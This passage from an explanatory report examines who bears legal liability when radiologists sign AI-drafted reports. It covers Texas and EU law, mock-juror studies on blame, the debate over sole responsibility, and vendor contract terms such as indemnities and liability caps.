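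Under Texas Senate Bill 1188, in force since 1 September 2025, a practitioner may use AI for diagnosis only if they review all records created with it, in a manner consistent with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. The practitioner must also tell patients about the use of AI. Civil penalties can reach $250,000 per violation. The law doesn't specify whether reviewing a drafted radiology report means reading the text or examining every image behind it. A careful department would assume it must examine the images, since the text can't reveal a finding that the draft omitted. AuntMinnie's *3 predictions on how AI could affect radiology* describes disclosure to patients as one focus of state legislation on AI, and adds that early adopters may face more lawsuits for a time.

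A hospital is generally liable for the negligence of doctors it employs (vicarious liability). Many American radiologists work for separate practices, so the practice may be the employer instead. A patient can also claim that the hospital itself was negligent, for example by switching on a tool without testing it or ignoring repeated alarms. The hospital would have a harder time defending against such a claim without records of the tests and monitoring described in earlier sections.

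A claim against the vendor usually alleges a defective design or inadequate warnings. The strictest liability rules apply only to products, and American courts have not agreed on when software counts as one. A vendor may also argue that it warned the doctor, who was responsible for passing the warning on or acting on it. Federal law largely protects vendors from such claims under state law if their device has full premarket approval, but few AI tools have it. Of the 691 devices in *Benefit-Risk Reporting*, three had full approval and 668 came through 510(k), the route for products similar to ones already on sale. That route gives vendors much less protection.

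No published judgment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have settled who pays when a radiologist signs an AI draft that is wrong. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that it used an invented case because there were too few real negligence cases involving medical AI. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that most malpractice claims settle privately, and that those that reach court can take years. Drafting tools are new enough that many relevant disputes may still be pending.

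### The new rules in the European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still applies to earlier ones. Under both, a patient must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The new directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs on a hospital computer or in the cloud. The manufacturer is also liable for defects that arise from updates under its control, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety.

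A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One missed bleed may not make an AI tool defective if the manufacturer clearly stated that the tool misses one in ten. The case for a defect would be stronger if the tool had a much higher miss rate on one brand of scanner and the manufacturer gave no warning.

A patient would struggle to prove this alone, because the vendor holds most of the evidence. If the patient presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results for that scanner, while protecting trade secrets. The court must then presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

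- The vendor fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breached a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of injury.
- An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the injury.

If the case is so technically complex that the patient still faces excessive difficulty proving that the tool was defective or that the defect caused the injury, the court presumes whatever the patient could not fully prove, as long as the patient shows it is likely. The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence, and an audit trail could decide the case. If the log shows that the tool correctly flagged the bleed ten minutes before sign-off, the claim against the vendor is likely to fail.

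A radiologist's mistake doesn't reduce what the patient can recover from the vendor. If a defective tool missed a bleed and the radiologist carelessly signed the draft, the patient can claim the full amount from the vendor, which may then try to recover part of it from the hospital. A hospital can also legally become a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and puts it into service, a risk to consider before retraining a model on local scans.

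Member states also had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so a hospital needs to check its own country's statute. If a country is late, patients there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private vendor, although courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. The date may also cause disputes about tools that hospitals bought before it and that have been updated since.

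National negligence law still governs claims against radiologists and most claims against hospitals. According to *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology*, a radiologist is liable only if there was harm, fault, and a causal link between them. In 2025, the European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability that would have made such claims easier to prove.

### How mock jurors assign blame

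Michael Bernstein, whose chest X-ray experiment was described earlier, has also led studies of how ordinary people judge radiologists who use AI. In one, described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 participants considered two hypothetical lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed abnormality in the chest. The researchers varied what they told participants about the AI. The table shows how many sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case.

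| What participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned its error rate | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The error rate in the third row was the false omission rate, the share of the tool's negative results that are wrong. The difference between 56% and 50% could be chance, so there is little evidence that an AI making the same mistake protects the radiologist unless jurors also know how often the AI errs. But disagreeing with a correct AI clearly made the radiologist look worse. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty" and suggests that people expect AI to be right about everything.

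A second experiment by the team, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (2026), tested whether the order of reading matters. The 282 participants read about a radiologist who reported no bleeding on a brain scan that AI had correctly flagged. A doctor then gave the patient a clot-dissolving drug, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result; in the other, the radiologist read it first without the result and then with it. In the single-reading version, 106 of 142 participants (75%) thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) in the two-reading version. The second figure is close to the 56% in the earlier experiment when AI wasn't mentioned.

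A second reading might therefore reduce the legal risk of disagreeing with AI, but it may not reduce errors. The bleed went unreported in both versions, and the experiments described earlier found no clear gain in accuracy from reading first without AI. Participants may simply have given the radiologist credit for more effort. Bernstein says in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that each practice has to weigh the lower liability against the extra reading time. A radiologist would also need a time-stamped record of the first reading to benefit in a real case. The experiment didn't test what happens when the AI also misses the bleed.

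Tacconelli and colleagues studied treatment advice instead of missed findings. They repeated an American experiment from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) and extended it to Germany, where judges rely heavily on court-appointed experts. Participants read about a cancer patient harmed by a chemotherapy dose. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or a different one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

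| Participants | Accepted standard dose | Rejected standard dose | Accepted non-standard dose | Rejected non-standard dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US adults | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.31 | About 6.1 | 5.79 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |

When the AI recommended standard care, all three groups rated a doctor who rejected the advice as less reasonable than one who accepted it, although the patient was harmed in both cases. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, accepting and rejecting the advice received similar ratings. The differences shouldn't be exaggerated, since every average rating was above the midpoint of the scale. The German physicians came from university hospitals and might judge differently from experienced court experts.

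Unlike real trials, mock verdicts can show how one fact changes people's judgement when everything else stays the same. But they can't predict how often radiologists will lose, because participants read a short summary alone and online, heard no opposing experts, did not debate the case with other jurors, and already knew that the patient had been harmed. The 75% is also not the chance of losing a lawsuit, since most lawsuits never reach a jury.

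The results may still affect behaviour. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both of Bernstein's studies, says in Penn State's account that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because of the consequences if they are wrong. Patients then bear the anxiety, discomfort and expense of unnecessary scans. Two radiologists in Kim and colleagues' aneurysm study similarly felt legally obliged to follow up marks they doubted. A department can reduce the pressure somewhat by recording the tool's local error rates. In the invented pneumothorax counts at the start, 95 of 140 flags were false, and a jury that knew this might be less surprised that a radiologist had dismissed one.

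### Should the signature carry full responsibility?

Radiologists disagree about who should be responsible for AI output. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* cites a 2024 survey of 572 members of the European Society of Radiology, in which 45% said that radiologists should keep full responsibility for AI outputs that influence clinical decisions. *Radiologist burnout* cites another survey of the society, in which 41% expected radiologists to bear legal responsibility for a bad outcome and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

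The case for holding the signing radiologist fully responsible is that they are the last person able to compare the report with the image. If the hospital and vendor share the blame, the radiologist may assume that their testing has made the check unnecessary, while the hospital and vendor assume the radiologist will catch what the testing missed. A signature would then mean only that someone had opened the report. Patients also benefit when one identifiable person must explain the decision.

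Critics reply that liability improves checking only if the person held liable can check better. In the experiments described earlier, even experienced readers followed wrong outputs, and paying radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference. A radiologist with 40 drafted CT reports to sign who spends two more minutes on each needs another 80 minutes in a shift that someone else planned. The hospital also chose the tool and how it displays output, and the vendor knows more than any radiologist about where the model fails. If only the radiologist is liable for errors, the hospital and vendor have less reason to make them easier to catch. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a systematic review, argues that as systems become more autonomous, the law needs to spread liability across clinicians, developers, manufacturers and healthcare organisations. The mock-juror studies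 also suggest that fear of blame may push radiologists to agree with the AI instead of examining its output.

Supporters of full responsibility can partly answer this by pointing out that a radiologist who lacks time can refuse to sign, and that personal liability gives the profession a strong reason to resist unsafe caseloads. Shared liability could remove that resistance, particularly if the employer pays for every mistake and earns more from faster reporting. But refusing to sign is realistic only if the radiologist won't lose work over it and patients waiting for urgent reports can get them elsewhere.

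Much of the disagreement disappears if compensating the patient is separate from holding people responsible for their own conduct. In England, NHS hospitals cover the damages when doctors they employ are negligent, but the General Medical Council can still discipline the doctor. A similar arrangement for AI would give hospitals a financial reason to test their tools and give radiologists enough time, while a radiologist who signed without opening the images would still face consequences. The investigation described above can help assign responsibility: the radiologist has more to explain if colleagues readily see the abnormality both with and without the draft, and the hospital and vendor have more to explain if colleagues see it only when the draft is hidden. This seems fairer than holding the signing radiologist solely responsible, and more likely to prevent a repeat, though nobody has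 compared error rates under the two systems.

### How contracts move the cost

Contracts can change who finally pays, whatever a court decides about the patient's claim. A vendor's contract may cap what the vendor owes the hospital, and may require the hospital to indemnify the vendor (cover its losses) if staff use the product outside its instructions. Suppose a patient wins €1.5 million from a hospital for harm caused by both a tool's defect and a radiologist's carelessness. If the contract caps the vendor's payments at one year's licence fee of €60,000, the hospital and its insurer must pay at least €1.44 million, even if the defect was the main cause.

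Under the new EU directive, a contract can't limit what the vendor owes the injured patient, so the patient could claim the whole sum from the vendor instead. The vendor might then use the indemnity to recover some of it from the hospital. The vendor has a strong argument if the instructions require a physician to review the complete study independently and the log shows that a 600-image CT was open for 40 seconds.

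Before signing a contract with the vendor, the hospital should ask for an indemnity against defects in the model and updates made without notice, and for a liability cap that bears some relation to the cost of a serious injury. It also needs a right to the vendor's logs and to its help with investigations, because it can't prove a defect without access to those records. Its insurer should confirm in writing that the policy covers AI-drafted reports. The hospital's agreement with an outside radiology practice needs the same attention, because a clause that makes the practice responsible for every signed report makes the radiologists pay for the hospital's choice of tool. Where one company owns both the practice and the software, an indemnity between the two may only move money within the same group, so the hospital needs an indemnity from a company with enough assets or insurance to pay.
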